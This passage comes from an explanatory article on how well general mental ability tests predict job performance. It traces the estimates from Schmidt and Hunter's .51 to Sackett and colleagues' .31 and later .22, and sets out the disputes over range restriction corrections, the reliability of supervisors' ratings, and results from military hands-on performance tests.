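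The rankings are less secure than they appear in the table because the review did not correct every method in the same way. Correcting for range restriction had added about .15 to the figure for GMA, but Hunter's data did not allow the same correction for work samples. The GMA figure also came only from jobs of medium complexity, while the figures for most other methods covered jobs at all levels. Sackett and colleagues consider an average across all jobs the fairer basis for comparison.

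Schmidt and Hunter also express the gains in money, by multiplying the expected gain in performance (in standard deviations) by the standard deviation of employees' yearly output in dollars. They estimate that this standard deviation is at least 40% of salary, or $16,000 for a job that pays $40,000. An employer who hires the top-scoring half of applicants would gain about $6,500 a year per person over random hiring if the validity is .51, and about $4,600 if it is .36, the figure without the range restriction correction. Either amount would easily cover the cost of a test, so the case for testing did not depend on that correction.

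### The 2016 estimate

In a 2016 working paper that updated the review, Schmidt, In-Sue Oh and Jonathan Shaffer raised their estimate of the validity of GMA tests to .65. The increase came mainly from a different correction for range restriction, which Hunter, Schmidt and Huy Le had published in 2006.

The older formula treats employers as if they had hired people on the test itself. In the GATB studies they had not, so any range restriction was indirect. An employer who hires on interviews may end up with employees of similar ability, but their test scores still contain random error from things like lucky guesses or a bad night's sleep. The scores therefore vary more than the employees' abilities do, and comparing scores understates how much hiring narrowed the range of ability.

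For instance, suppose the variance of applicants' scores is 100, of which 20 is random error, so the test's reliability is .80. If the variance among employees is 45 (a spread ratio of √(45/100), or about .67), error still accounts for 20 of it. That leaves 25 for real ability, compared with 80 among applicants, so the spread ratio for real ability is √(25/80), or about .56. Correcting with this smaller ratio raises the validity more than correcting with .67.

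Salgado and Moscoso describe an earlier use of the method on Hunter and Hunter's results, grouped into three levels of job complexity. The validities rose from .56, .50 and .39 to .68, .62 and .50.

The size of the increase depends on how reliable the test is. With the same inputs as before (.28, .60 and .67) and a test reliability of .80, the newer method gives a validity of .63. Salgado and Moscoso put the reliability of Hunter's total score at .94, which gives only .53 because a reliable test has little random error to allow for. Both results still depend on the assumption that employees' scores had only 67% of the applicants' spread. If the figure were 90%, the method would give about .40 with the more reliable test and .42 with the less reliable one.

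## Why have later estimates fallen to .31 and .22?

Hunter's .51 depends on the assumption that employees' test scores had only 67% of the applicants' spread. In 2022 Sackett and colleagues challenged that assumption, along with similar ones behind the figures for other hiring methods, and put the validity of ability tests at .31. Most of that drop comes from removing a correction from the old data. A later meta-analysis of studies from this century found a validity of .22 because correlations in the new data were weaker.

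### Why one correction doesn't fit every study

Correcting for range restriction requires the spread of scores among applicants as well as employees, but a concurrent study tests only current employees. Meta-analysts usually took the average ratio of the two spreads from the few predictive studies that reported both and applied it to every study they had collected.

A 2003 meta-analysis of European studies, led by Jesús Salgado, illustrates the problem. It covered 120 studies but had the ratio of employees' to applicants' score spread for only 20 of them, and that ratio averaged about 62%. The average observed validity was .29. Correcting for unreliable performance measures raised it to .40, and applying the 62% to all the studies raised it to .62, even though 78% of them were concurrent.

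Sackett and colleagues argue that this method works only if the studies that report a ratio are typical of the rest, which they usually aren't. About 80% of the studies in meta-analyses of hiring methods are concurrent. The share is 74% for interviews, 76% for integrity tests and 98% for work samples.

In a predictive study, the employer may have hired people partly on the test, which removes low scores from the sample. In a concurrent study, the employer hired people some other way, perhaps by interview, and a researcher tested them later. Hiring by interview narrows the spread of test scores only to the extent that interview ratings correlate with test scores.

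A short calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that hiring removes a share *k* of the variance in whatever the employer hires on, and that this measure correlates at *r* with the test. Hiring then removes *r*²*k* of the variance in test scores, so the employees' spread as a fraction of the applicants' is

√(1 − *r*²*k*).

Hiring the top-scoring half of applicants removes about 64% of the variance in the scores used to choose them. If an employer hires on the test itself (*r* = 1), the standard deviation of employees' test scores is √.36, or 60%, of the applicants'. If the employer hires on an interview that correlates at .50 with the test, it is √(1 − .25 × .64), or 92%.

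Sackett and colleagues searched for correlations between different kinds of hiring method and found none above about .50. Ability tests correlate at .30 with structured interviews, for example, and at .48 with job knowledge tests. They conclude that concurrent studies usually involve little restriction. They then calculated what the validity of ability tests would be under different assumptions about how employers had hired the people in the studies:

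| Correlation between the hiring method and the ability test | Employer hires 50% of applicants | Employer hires 10% | Employer hires 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| .30 | .31 | .32 | .32 |
| .50 | .33 | .34 | .34 |
| .70 | .36 | .39 | .40 |
| .90 | .42 | .48 | .50 |

The estimate comes close to .51 only if we assume that employers in all the studies hired one applicant in a hundred, using something almost identical to the ability test. A few studies may resemble this, such as those where a company replaces one ability test with another and tries the new one on its current staff.

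Some meta-analysts had also guessed the spread from the share of applicants an employer hired, which assumes that the employer hired on the test alone. Sackett and colleagues checked this method against SAT scores at 174 colleges, which on average made offers to 62% of applicants. If colleges had chosen on SAT scores alone, that offer rate would have left students' scores with about 65% of the applicants' spread. The actual figure was about 83%, because colleges also look at grades, essays and much else.

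### How the estimate became .31

When Sackett and colleagues had no trustworthy figure for the applicants' spread, they made no correction for range restriction. They call this the principle of conservative estimation, and they accept that it yields a slight underestimate. For ability tests they combined four sets of studies:

| Studies | People | Observed validity | Corrected for unreliable performance measures |
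|---|---|---|---|
| Aptitude battery (GATB), older studies | 38,620 | .25 | .32 |
| Aptitude battery (GATB), newer studies | 38,251 | .21 | .27 |
| European studies | 9,554 | .29 | .40 |
| UK studies | 2,469 | .22 | .28 |
| Average, weighted by number of people | 88,894 | .24 | .31 |

Removing the range restriction correction from Hunter's calculation lowers the estimate from .51 to .36, three quarters of the total fall to .31. The other .05 comes from including jobs of all complexity levels instead of only medium-complexity jobs, and from adding the other sets of studies.

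The remaining choices change the result only moderately. Sackett and colleagues get .33 if they assume a criterion reliability of .52 instead of .60. They get .34 if they assume what they consider the largest plausible range restriction, with employers hiring 1 applicant in 20 by a method that correlates at .50 with the test. Making both changes gives .36.

The same review lowered the estimates for most other hiring methods, and the ranking changed. Structured interviews ranked first at .42, and ability tests fell to fifth.

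### Variation between workplaces

An average validity doesn't tell an employer what to expect in one workplace. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 table gave only averages, and Sackett and colleagues added the standard deviation of validity between settings, after allowing for sampling error and for differences in how reliably the studies measured performance. They also gave a lower value, which about nine in ten settings should exceed:

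| Hiring method | Average validity | Standard deviation | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .42 | .19 | .18 |
| Job knowledge test | .40 | .13 | .23 |
| Biodata, scored by what predicted performance before | .38 | .09 | .26 |
| Work sample | .33 | .09 | .21 |
| GMA test | .31 | .14 | .13 |
| Integrity test | .31 | .20 | .05 |
| Unstructured interview | .19 | .16 | −.01 |

Biodata are questionnaires about an applicant's past, such as previous jobs and achievements. Their average validity is lower than that of structured interviews, but the low end of their range is higher, so an employer who wants to avoid a poor result might prefer them.

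For GMA tests, the middle 80% of settings should have validities between about .13 and .49. If validities follow a bell curve, only one or two settings in a hundred would have validities below zero. Ability tests therefore have some validity almost everywhere, but a test with a validity of .49 is nearly four times as useful as one with a validity of .13.

Some of this variation may not reflect real differences between workplaces. In some studies supervisors rate only the quality of the work, in others they also rate teamwork or conduct, and many reports leave this out. Uncorrected range restriction would also add variation if it is severe in some studies and slight in others. In *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, Ones and Viswesvaran (2023) suspect that this happened in the newest research.

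### Studies from this century

Hunter's data were at least 50 years old by 2022. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) covers only studies from this century, with 153 samples and 40,740 people. The average observed validity was .16. Correcting for unreliable performance measures, and for range restriction in the predictive studies only, raised it to .22, with a standard deviation of .11. An earlier version, which Griebie and colleagues presented at a conference in 2022, covered 113 studies and gave .23. Paul Sackett is an author of both.

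The range restriction dispute can't explain this second fall, because the observed validity dropped from .24 to .16 before any correction. Even under Hunter's assumption that employees have 67% of the applicants' spread in test scores, correcting a validity of .16 with a criterion reliability of .60 would raise it to only about .30.

Griebie and colleagues suggest that work has changed. Manufacturing jobs dominated the older studies, where supervisors could rate people largely on the quantity and quality of what they made. More people now work in teams, and their ratings also reflect how well they cooperate and help colleagues, which depends less on cognitive ability. Tests may predict technical work as well as they ever did but predict overall ratings less well, because technical work is now a smaller part of those ratings.

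Critics find the lower estimates hard to accept. Hunter's data showed higher validities in more complex jobs, and Cucina and Hayes point out that American jobs have grown more complex since the 1970s, so the validity of ability tests should have risen. In *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues answer that jobs also now require more interpersonal skill, which could outweigh the effect of complexity.

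The estimates may also have fallen because applicants have changed. *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates and general mental ability* (Steel and Fariborzi, 2024) analysed 649 validity coefficients from four periods for the GATB and the Wonderlic, an ability test that employers give to applicants. Correlations fell sharply over time, before and after correction. Applicants for the same occupation had also become more alike in their Wonderlic scores, which Steel and Fariborzi attribute to rising education. Many employers now require a degree, which screens applicants for ability before they take any test.

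This would reduce a test's validity among applicants even if ability mattered as much as before. Suppose a test correlates at .40 with performance in the whole workforce, but a degree requirement narrows the spread of applicants' scores to 70% of the workforce's. The correlation among applicants would be only about .29. That is the relevant figure for the employer, because people without degrees never apply. Steel and Fariborzi find that correcting for range restriction now makes little difference in about 75% of cases when researchers compare employees with recent applicants for the same occupation rather than with the whole population.

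They also report that the most extreme historical and contemporary estimates differ 16-fold in variance explained (42.3% and 2.6%). The corresponding correlations, about .65 and .16, differ fourfold.

### What the critics reply

In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth argue that a general rule against correcting for range restriction in concurrent studies is wrong, because the restriction can be large and differs between kinds of test. It did differ in the meta-analyses that Sackett and colleagues reviewed, where employees had about 60% of the applicants' spread in scores on ability tests and 80% to 90% on personality tests. However, the figures for ability tests came partly from guesses based on hiring rates.

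Ones and Viswesvaran add that hiring is only one of the processes that narrow the spread. Employers dismiss weak recruits during probation and promote the best ones out of the job, and strong candidates turn down offers. Some employers also run concurrent studies to check a test they already use for hiring, so the employees in those studies did get their jobs partly through the test.

The critics also argue that if predictive studies involved much more restriction than concurrent ones, their observed correlations should be lower. Cucina and Hayes cite a 1980 meta-analysis of clerical jobs in which the correlations averaged .23 in predictive studies and .21 in concurrent ones, and conclude that restriction was similar in both. Ones and Viswesvaran cite the same pattern in other data, including the GATB studies.

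The difficulty with this comparison is that "predictive" covers two different kinds of study. In some, the employer used the test scores to hire people. In others, the researcher filed the scores away and the employer never saw them, as in all the GATB studies. Only the first kind should show heavy restriction, and the 1980 meta-analysis did not separate them. Sackett and colleagues point to a 1984 meta-analysis by Neal Schmitt and others that did:

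| Type of study | Average observed validity of ability tests |
|---|---|
| Concurrent | .34 |
| Predictive, scores not used in hiring | .30 |
| Predictive, scores used in hiring | .26 |

This is the order to expect if Sackett and colleagues are right. But the differences are modest, and the three groups of studies may have covered different jobs, so the comparison doesn't measure the amount of restriction in either kind of study.

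### The missing applicants in Hunter's data

Much of the dispute concerns the GATB, which supplied about 86% of the people behind the .31. To correct for range restriction, Hunter compared employees with the whole workforce. A National Academy of Sciences committee objected in 1989 that he should have compared them with the applicants for each job. Cucina and Hayes cite this objection to dispute Sackett and colleagues' description of the flaw as "previously unnoticed". The committee made no correction for range restriction and assumed a criterion reliability of .80, which gave validities of .28 for the older studies and .23 for the newer ones. These estimates were well known and had been published nine years before Schmidt and Hunter's review.

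Cucina and Hayes defend Hunter's comparison because jobseekers of all kinds took the battery. They found that only 4% of the studies covered jobs requiring a degree, and they doubt that people sort themselves into jobs by ability, since most can't judge their own ability well. But if employers set few requirements and people didn't sort themselves, employees' scores should have varied nearly as much as the workforce's, which makes Hunter's 67% harder to explain. Cucina and Hayes acknowledge that nobody has a solid explanation.

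In 1994, Sackett and a colleague found that test scores vary about 10% less, on average, among applicants for a given job than across the workforce. Ones and Viswesvaran argue that researchers should adjust for this difference instead of abandoning the correction, and they say a quick analysis of the GATB manual seems to confirm Hunter's ratios.

Sackett and colleagues have since made the adjustment. For the newer GATB studies they had the original data, and the estimated spread among applicants was only 6% larger than among employees. For the older studies they used Salgado and Moscoso's reanalysis, which found a ratio of .77, compared with Hunter's .67. The 10% adjustment raises this to .86.

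These ratios can all go into Hunter's formula, starting from the .36 that he had for medium-complexity jobs before he corrected for range restriction:

| Source of the ratio | Employees' spread as a fraction of applicants' | Corrected validity |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter | .67 | .51 |
| Hunter, with the 10% adjustment | .74 | .46 |
| Salgado and Moscoso, with the 10% adjustment | .86 | .41 |
| Newer GATB studies | .94 | .38 |
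| No correction | 1.00 | .36 |

The evidence favours a validity estimate well below .51 but slightly above one with no correction for range restriction. Using range restriction ratios of .86 for the older GATB studies and .94 for the newer ones would raise Sackett and colleagues' overall estimate from .31 to about .33.

Cucina and Hayes also point out that Hunter's method gave a validity of .56 for predicting success in training, and that a study of ten US Navy schools using a different correction found .546. This agreement would be surprising if Hunter's method were badly wrong. Sackett and colleagues reply that the Navy had admitted its trainees partly on their test scores, so a large correction is plausible there. In the newer GATB studies of training, by contrast, the estimated spread of scores among applicants was only 1% larger than among employees. The agreement could therefore be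 a coincidence, although Sackett and colleagues had not yet fully reanalysed the research on training.

### What would settle the dispute?

The two sides disagree partly about what to do when the applicants' spread is unknown. Sackett and colleagues would rather understate a test's validity slightly than risk overstating it greatly. Ones and Viswesvaran respond that a conservative estimate is biased by definition, and that researchers should aim for the most accurate figure. Making no correction also assumes that the ratio of employees' spread to applicants' spread is 1.00. Sackett and colleagues stress that they favour correction wherever the necessary information exists in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, their reply to Oh, Le and Roth.

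Sackett and colleagues propose that an employer running a concurrent study also give the test to its current applicants, without using the scores to hire anyone, and compare the spread of their scores with that of its employees. If many employers did this and recorded how they had hired their existing staff, meta-analysts could correct each study with its own ratio of employee to applicant spread. A ratio near .90 in typical concurrent studies would support Sackett and colleagues, and one near .70 would support their critics.

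Employers could also compare validities directly by testing both employees and applicants who had not been screened on the test. Fine (2025) made this kind of comparison using consumer samples of 2,942 and 2,880 people from two large financial institutions. The same assessment had similar observed validities among incumbents and applicants. The applicants showed signs of presenting themselves favourably, which suggests that the assessment relied on self-reports, so the result might not hold for an ability test.

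The newest estimate may also depend on which studies researchers publish. By 2000 most psychologists already accepted that ability tests predict job performance, so Ones and Viswesvaran suspect that later studies mostly set out to promote some new method over ability tests. Sackett and colleagues found similar validities in studies where a new method improved on ability tests alone, studies where it didn't, and studies that never addressed the question. Unpublished studies from consultants did not differ significantly from published ones either.

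The argument continues. In September 2025 several of the main critics, including Oh, Ones, Viswesvaran, Cucina and Hayes, published *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025), a joint article supporting the continued use of the tests in hiring and admissions.

### What the fall means for an employer

The money gain that Schmidt and Hunter calculated is proportional to validity, a result that Oh and Le credit to the psychologist Hubert Brogden, writing in 1949. Per person hired, the expected yearly gain over random hiring is

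*r* × *z* × *SD* − cost,

where *r* is the operational validity, *z* is the average test score of the people hired (in standard deviations above the applicants' average), *SD* is the standard deviation of yearly output in money, and the cost is what the employer spends on testing for each person hired. For Schmidt and Hunter's $40,000 job, where *SD* is $16,000, the gains before subtracting the cost are:

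| Applicants hired | Average score of those hired (*z*) | Validity .51 | Validity .31 | Validity .22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.80 | $6,500 | $4,000 | $2,800 |
| Top fifth | 1.40 | $11,400 | $6,900 | $4,900 |
| Top tenth | 1.75 | $14,300 | $8,700 | $6,200 |

At any hiring rate, a fall in validity from .51 to .22 removes 57% of the gain from testing. The remaining gain would still be worth many times the price of an inexpensive test. To make up the difference, an employer who used to hire the top half of applicants would have to attract enough applicants to hire only the top 8%.

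Few employers choose between a test and random hiring, so what the test adds to other methods matters more in practice. Sackett and colleagues examined a battery made up of an ability test, a conscientiousness test, biodata, a structured interview, an integrity test and a situational judgment test, which asks applicants what they would do in described work situations.

| Validity of the battery | Older estimates | Revised estimates |
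|---|---|---|
| All six methods | .66 | .61 |
| Without the ability test | .46 | .56 |
| Loss from dropping the ability test | .20 | .05 |

For an employer who hires the top half of applicants, the loss of .20 would cost about $2,600 a year per person in the $40,000 job, and the loss of .05 about $640. The battery still predicts performance well without the ability test, mainly because biodata and integrity tests get much more weight under the revised figures. Gerald Barrett and Dennis Doverspike objected that no real employer would use all six methods. But Sackett and colleagues had also tried every smaller combination, and on average, combinations with an ability test predicted performance no better than combinations of the same size without one.

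Ability tests still have practical advantages. Work samples and job knowledge tests suit only applicants who already know the job, structured interviews take too long when thousands of people apply, and biodata need a large study before anyone can score them. Sackett and colleagues still consider ability the best available predictor for jobs with long and expensive training. An employer who replaces an ability test with a job knowledge test still selects partly on ability, because scores on the two correlate at .50, according to Cucina and Hayes.

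### Where average scores differ between groups

If two groups of applicants have different average scores on a test, an employer who hires the top scorers will hire a smaller share of the lower-scoring group. This is called adverse impact. An average difference doesn't show how any one applicant will score or why the groups differ. In the United States, the average difference between White and Black test takers is .79 standard deviations on GMA tests, the largest for any method in Sackett and colleagues' review. It is .23 for structured interviews and .10 for integrity tests.

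Suppose that an employer sets a pass mark that half of the higher-scoring group reach, and that scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread. The employer can use an ability test, a structured interview or the sum of the two, which correlate at .30:

| Method | Validity, 1998 figures | Validity, 2022 figures | Difference between groups, in standard deviations | Share of the lower-scoring group who pass |
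|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability test | .51 | .31 | .79 | 21% |
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .23 | 41% |
| Both, weighted equally | .63 | .45 | .63 | 26% |

With the 1998 figures, adding the ability test to the interview raised validity from .51 to .63, a substantial benefit to weigh against the lower pass rate. With the 2022 figures, it raises validity only from .42 to .45, and the pass rate still falls from 41% to 26%. If the ability test's validity is .22, weighting the two equally gives a combined validity of .40, lower than the interview's alone, so the test would help only if the employer gave it less weight than the interview.

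Researchers call this conflict the validity–diversity trade-off. For decades the usual advice was that employers could reduce adverse impact by giving ability tests less weight, but only with a large loss in performance. Berry, Lievens and colleagues revisit that advice in *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix* because the loss now appears much smaller. How an employer should weigh predicted performance against workforce diversity is a value judgment that validity coefficients cannot settle.

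Replacing the ability test doesn't always reduce the difference much. The difference is .67 for work samples and .54 for job knowledge tests, although some of these estimates come from current employees and may change with better data on applicants. Ones and Viswesvaran also warn that underestimating the validity of ability tests could lead employers to use methods with little evidence behind them, such as games and emotional intelligence tests.

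## Do ability tests predict the work itself or supervisors' ratings of it?

The estimates of .51, .31 and .22 all describe how well ability tests predict supervisors' ratings of employees. These ratings are the most widely used measure of job performance in research on hiring because they are easy to collect and suit almost any job. A factory can count the parts a machinist makes, but nobody has a similar count for a nurse or an office manager. The National Research Council warns that supervisors tend to give one overall judgment even when the form is detailed, and that how much they like the employee affects it.

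### How far do supervisors agree?

In *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (1996), Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt pooled studies in which two supervisors rated the same employees. The two supervisors' overall ratings had an average correlation of .52. Ratings by the same supervisor on two occasions agreed more closely.

Zhou and colleagues presented newer figures at a 2022 conference, with average agreement of .61 for non-managers and .46 for managers. The published version, *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024), covers 132 samples and gives higher figures of .68 for non-managers, .57 for managers and .65 overall. It advises researchers to use a figure for the job they are studying instead of one average for all jobs.

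The choice matters because researchers divide the observed validity by the square root of the agreement figure. The table applies this correction to the average observed validity in the older studies (.24) and in studies from this century (.16):

| Agreement between ratings | Source of the figure | .24 becomes | .16 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| .46 | Managers, 2022 | .35 | .24 |
| .52 | 1996 meta-analysis | .33 | .22 |
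| .57 | Managers, 2024 | .32 | .21 |
| .60 | Hunter's assumption | .31 | .21 |
| .68 | Non-managers, 2024 | .29 | .19 |
| .86 | One supervisor's own consistency | .26 | .17 |

Sackett and colleagues point out that the higher of two estimates of agreement between supervisors is the cautious choice, because lower agreement means a larger correction. No plausible estimate closes the gap between the older and newer studies, since correcting .16 to .31 would require agreement of only about .27.

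The choice of agreement figure can still change the ranking of hiring methods. Assessment centres, where assessors watch candidates for management do simulated tasks for a day or more, had an estimated validity of .29. Sackett and colleagues raised the estimate to .33 when they switched to the 2022 agreement figure for managers, which moved assessment centres from eighth place to a tie for fourth. The 2024 figure for managers would give only about .30.

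Researchers also dispute whether disagreement between supervisors is error. Kevin Murphy and Richard DeShon argue that two supervisors may look for different things in the same employee, so researchers should correct only for each supervisor's own inconsistency. That would mean using a figure like .86 and making a much smaller correction. The 1996 meta-analysis says this is inappropriate and biases the results. *Selection tests work better than we think they do* adds that a test can't predict how an applicant will get on with a supervisor they haven't met, so it can predict at most the part of a rating that comes from the person rated. This seems the better argument if the employer wants to know how good the employee's work will be under any supervisor. If the employer wants to forecast one particular supervisor's rating, the disagreement is part of the outcome and should not be corrected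 for.

### Richardson and Norgate's critique

Correcting for disagreement between supervisors cannot remove errors they share. If two supervisors both overrate tall employees, their ratings will agree, and their shared prejudice will be counted as real performance.

Richardson and Norgate (2015), in *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?*, argue that much of what supervisors' ratings measure may be this kind of social impression. They cite research in which height, facial attractiveness, age and unconscious ethnic bias influenced ratings, as well as the halo effect, in which a good impression in one respect raises the ratings in every other. In a meta-analysis of salespeople, general ability correlated at .40 with supervisors' ratings but only .04 with sales.

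Whether the tests predict the work or the ratings matters to psychologists because they use job performance as evidence that the tests measure intelligence. Job performance seems a more independent check than school results, but its value as a check depends on how accurately the work is recorded.

They have three main objections to the corrections:

- Few studies measured how consistent their ratings were, so meta-analysts took an average from those that did and applied it to the rest.
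- The formulas treat the studies as a random sample of workplaces, although researchers had to find employers willing to take part.
- The formulas treat disagreement as random, although supervisors in different workplaces may disagree for systematic reasons.

They conclude that a corrected validity is best read as a theoretical maximum, but shared errors in ratings can also make a validity too low. Suppose half the variance in what supervisors agree on reflects the work and the other half reflects things unrelated to ability, such as height. A test that correlates at .31 with the agreed rating would correlate at about .44 with the work. If supervisors instead mistake articulate employees for competent ones, and articulate people do better on the test, the validity could be too high.

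Richardson and Norgate also suggest that the correlation may have little to do with ability. Confidence, anxiety, motivation and stress affect both test performance and job performance, and could produce a correlation between them. They cite a correlation of −.33 between test anxiety and test performance.

Richardson and Norgate also doubt that ability matters more in complex jobs. Between the older and newer aptitude battery studies, observed validity fell from .30 to .25 for professional and managerial jobs but rose from .14 to .19 for unskilled jobs. In the newer studies it was lowest, at .15, for complex technical jobs. The newer data therefore support the usual claim much less clearly than the older data do. Richardson and Norgate think any remaining link between validity and job complexity could come from better working conditions in complex jobs and from supervisors who share their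 employees' social background.

If their account is right and ability tests predict supervisors' ratings mainly because able people make a good impression, the tests should be worse at predicting measures of the work that depend less on impressions.

### What happens with other criteria

In the 1980s the US armed services measured job performance with hands-on tests, in which a soldier carried out a set task, such as repairing a broken radio, while a trained observer marked on a checklist whether each step was correct. The Army's part of this research, Project A, gathered about 270 measures of each soldier, including hands-on tests, written tests of job knowledge, and ratings from supervisors and fellow soldiers.

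Cucina and Hayes use the results to argue that research based on ratings understates the value of ability tests. In Project A, general mental ability predicted a ratings factor at only .15 but "general soldiering proficiency", which covers tasks common to many Army jobs, at .65. It predicted "core technical proficiency", the tasks central to a soldier's own job, at .63. Other studies they cite show a similar contrast, although each figure carries different corrections:

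| Criterion | Observed validity | Corrected validity | What the researchers corrected for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A, ratings factor | – | .15 | Range restriction |
| Project A, general soldiering proficiency | .47 | .65 | Range restriction |
| Project A, core technical proficiency | .43 | .63 | Range restriction |
| Ratings, studies outside the aptitude battery | – | .27 | Unreliable criterion |
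| Hands-on tests, same set of research | – | .49 | Unreliable criterion |
| Ratings, logic-based reasoning tests | .17 | .27 | Both |
| Work simulations, logic-based reasoning tests | .46 | .60 | Both |
| Training results, logic-based reasoning tests | .46 | .60 | Both |
| Final grades at military training schools | – | .44 | Range restriction |

The gap between .15 and .65 exaggerates how much better ability tests predict real work than they predict ratings. The .15 is the correlation with a "ratings method factor", which captures what scores have in common because researchers gathered them in the same way, such as one supervisor's general leniency, so a low correlation is unsurprising. The .65 is the correlation with a combination that includes written knowledge tests as well as hands-on tests and ratings. Ability tests are also written, and people who are good at answering written questions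 will do well on both ability and knowledge tests. In all 13 Army and Marine Corps jobs where the National Research Council could compare them, aptitude scores predicted written knowledge tests better than hands-on tests.

Comparisons that apply the same corrections to both criteria are fairer. In the data John Hunter collected outside the aptitude battery, ability tests had a validity of .49 for predicting hands-on test scores and .27 for predicting ratings. For the logic-based tests, the difference appeared even in the raw correlations. However, the work simulations only approximate the job, and ability tests may predict them better partly because they resemble a test.

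Correlations with hands-on tests alone are more modest. The National Research Council reports that the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT), which the services use to screen recruits, had a median correlation of .26 with hands-on scores across 23 military jobs, or .38 after correction for range restriction. The uncorrected .26 is barely higher than the .24 for civilian ratings. But recruits had to pass the AFQT to enlist, so the correction is justified even by Sackett and colleagues' standards. Cucina and colleagues later pooled hands-on tests from four services and found an operational validity of .44 for the AFQT and .55 for combinations of cognitive tests.

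The results also varied between jobs. The uncorrected correlation was .10 for air traffic controllers and .49 for Marine machinegunners, and sampling error probably explains only some of the difference.

These results count against the idea that ability predicts ratings only because able people make a better impression on their supervisors. Ability predicts task skill at least as well as it predicts ratings, and probably better. Confidence and anxiety could still explain the link between test scores and task skill, since soldiers who are nervous in a written test may also be nervous in front of an observer with a checklist.

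Ratings and hands-on tests measure largely different things. In nine Army jobs, hands-on scores correlated at only .18 to .28 with ratings, but at .35 to .57 with written tests of job knowledge. A supervisor's rating is therefore a poor substitute for watching someone work, though it may include qualities that a hands-on test misses, such as effort, leadership and discipline. In Project A, personality and interest measures improved the prediction of those qualities and were sometimes the best predictors of them.

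### Best effort or everyday work?

Sackett and colleagues accept that ability predicts scores on hands-on tests well, but they think such tests measure maximum performance, or what people can do when they try their hardest. Most soldiers will do their best for a short time while being observed. Employers usually care more about typical performance, which is what people do over months. Typical performance depends on effort as well as skill, so ability should predict it less well.

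Cucina and Hayes doubt that hands-on tests capture only best effort. Researchers often tell participants that their scores will be used only for research, which gives them less reason to try hard. In Project A, personality scores correlated with the two proficiency measures at .25 and .26, and with the ratings factor at .18. If everyone had been trying equally hard, they argue, personality should have mattered less. This is weak evidence, because a conscientious soldier may have learned more during training and would do better even if everyone tried equally hard on the test, and because the proficiency measures included some ratings.

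Their second reply is stronger. Even if hands-on tests measure best effort, core tasks are an important part of a job, and a good rating doesn't show that an employee can do them. A reliable mechanic, for example, has to be able to find the fault as well as try every day.

Records of everyday work could help settle the question, because they don't depend on a supervisor's opinion and aren't collected on a special occasion. In a 1988 study, Sackett and two colleagues measured how many items supermarket cashiers processed per minute in four separate weeks. Cashiers' speeds in any two weeks correlated at about .80, and the four-week average had a reliability of .95, far higher than that of supervisors' ratings. But sales records depend partly on the salesperson's territory and product, which may be one reason why ability correlated with sales at only .04.

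Sackett and colleagues suggest that the right criterion depends on the employer. If strong training and leadership get nearly everyone to work close to their best, an organisation should select people for maximum performance and give ability tests more weight than it would if effort varied widely.

Hands-on tests show that differences in skill last for years. The services tested 7,093 people in the 23 jobs and grouped them by AFQT score and time in service. Hands-on scores rose with experience at every AFQT level, but people with the lowest AFQT scores and more than three years of service still did slightly worse than people in their first year with the highest AFQT scores. The people at each stage were different, and some weak performers had probably left, so the comparison can't show how any one person improved.

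### From ability to job knowledge to performance

Kulikowski's *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* summarises the usual explanation for these results, which is that people with higher ability acquire more job knowledge, and acquire it faster, so they do the job better. For example, a new electrician with high ability learns the wiring rules sooner and remembers more of them, so she doesn't have to work them out on every visit.

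Schmidt, Hunter and Outerbridge (1986) examined how ability, job knowledge, work samples and supervisors' ratings are linked, using data from four studies with 1,474 people. They used path analysis, a method that splits a correlation into separate steps. According to Richardson and Norgate, supervisors' ratings in this research correlated at .3 with job knowledge but hardly at all with performance on work samples. Supervisors may find it easier to notice what employees know, from their questions and answers, than to watch them work.

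If ability affects performance only through job knowledge, the correlation between ability and performance equals the correlation between ability and knowledge multiplied by the correlation between knowledge and performance. Cucina and Hayes put the correlation between ability and knowledge at about .50. In the military research, the median correlation between written knowledge tests and hands-on scores was about .46. The product is .23, close to the observed .26 between the AFQT and hands-on scores. The figures come from different groups of people, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that job knowledge could account for most of the link between ability and performance.

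*The Impact of Job Knowledge in the Cognitive Ability-Performance Relationship* reports a similar result from an experiment in which 200 undergraduates took an ability test and a written test of job knowledge, then dispatched trucks in a computer simulation. The knowledge test predicted their performance better than the ability test did. Ability accounted for 12% of the variance in performance (a correlation of about .35), and this effect was entirely indirect, through job knowledge.

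The researchers who ran the experiment recommend replacing ability tests with job knowledge tests. Richardson and Norgate warn that people also gain job knowledge through experience, so it doesn't only reflect ability. The experiment can't rule this out, because the researchers measured the students' knowledge but didn't vary how much they learned.

The rule also helps to explain why job-specific measures often predict performance better than general ones. If ability affects performance only through job knowledge, its correlation with performance is the product of two correlations below 1, so it is smaller than either. A test of job knowledge must then predict performance better than a test of ability. A knowledge test also reflects whatever else helped the person learn, such as ten years in the trade.

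In 1968 the psychologists Paul Wernimont and John Campbell described employee selection as a choice between signs and samples. A sign is a general quality, such as ability or conscientiousness, that an employer thinks the job requires. A sample is behaviour similar to the job itself. To choose a chef, an employer could use a reasoning test as a sign or ask each applicant to cook a meal as a sample. Sackett and colleagues find that the best predictors in their revised ranking are specific to a job, including structured interviews and job knowledge tests, which they see as support for samples. But the advantage is small for work samples, the most direct example, which have an estimated validity of .33, compared with .31 for ability tests.

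### One test, several validities

Even within one job, the same test can predict some tasks well and others hardly at all. The Marine Corps tested its riflemen on 12 basic duties, live rifle fire and some more advanced tasks. The National Research Council reports how scores on each task correlated with a general aptitude score from the recruits' entrance tests:

| Task | Correlation with general aptitude | Reliability of the task score | Correlation corrected for that reliability |
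|---|---|---|---|
| Land navigation | .51 | .73 | .60 |
| First aid | .29 | .27 | .56 |
| Live rifle fire | .13 | .45 | .19 |
| Hand grenades | .02 | .25 | .04 |

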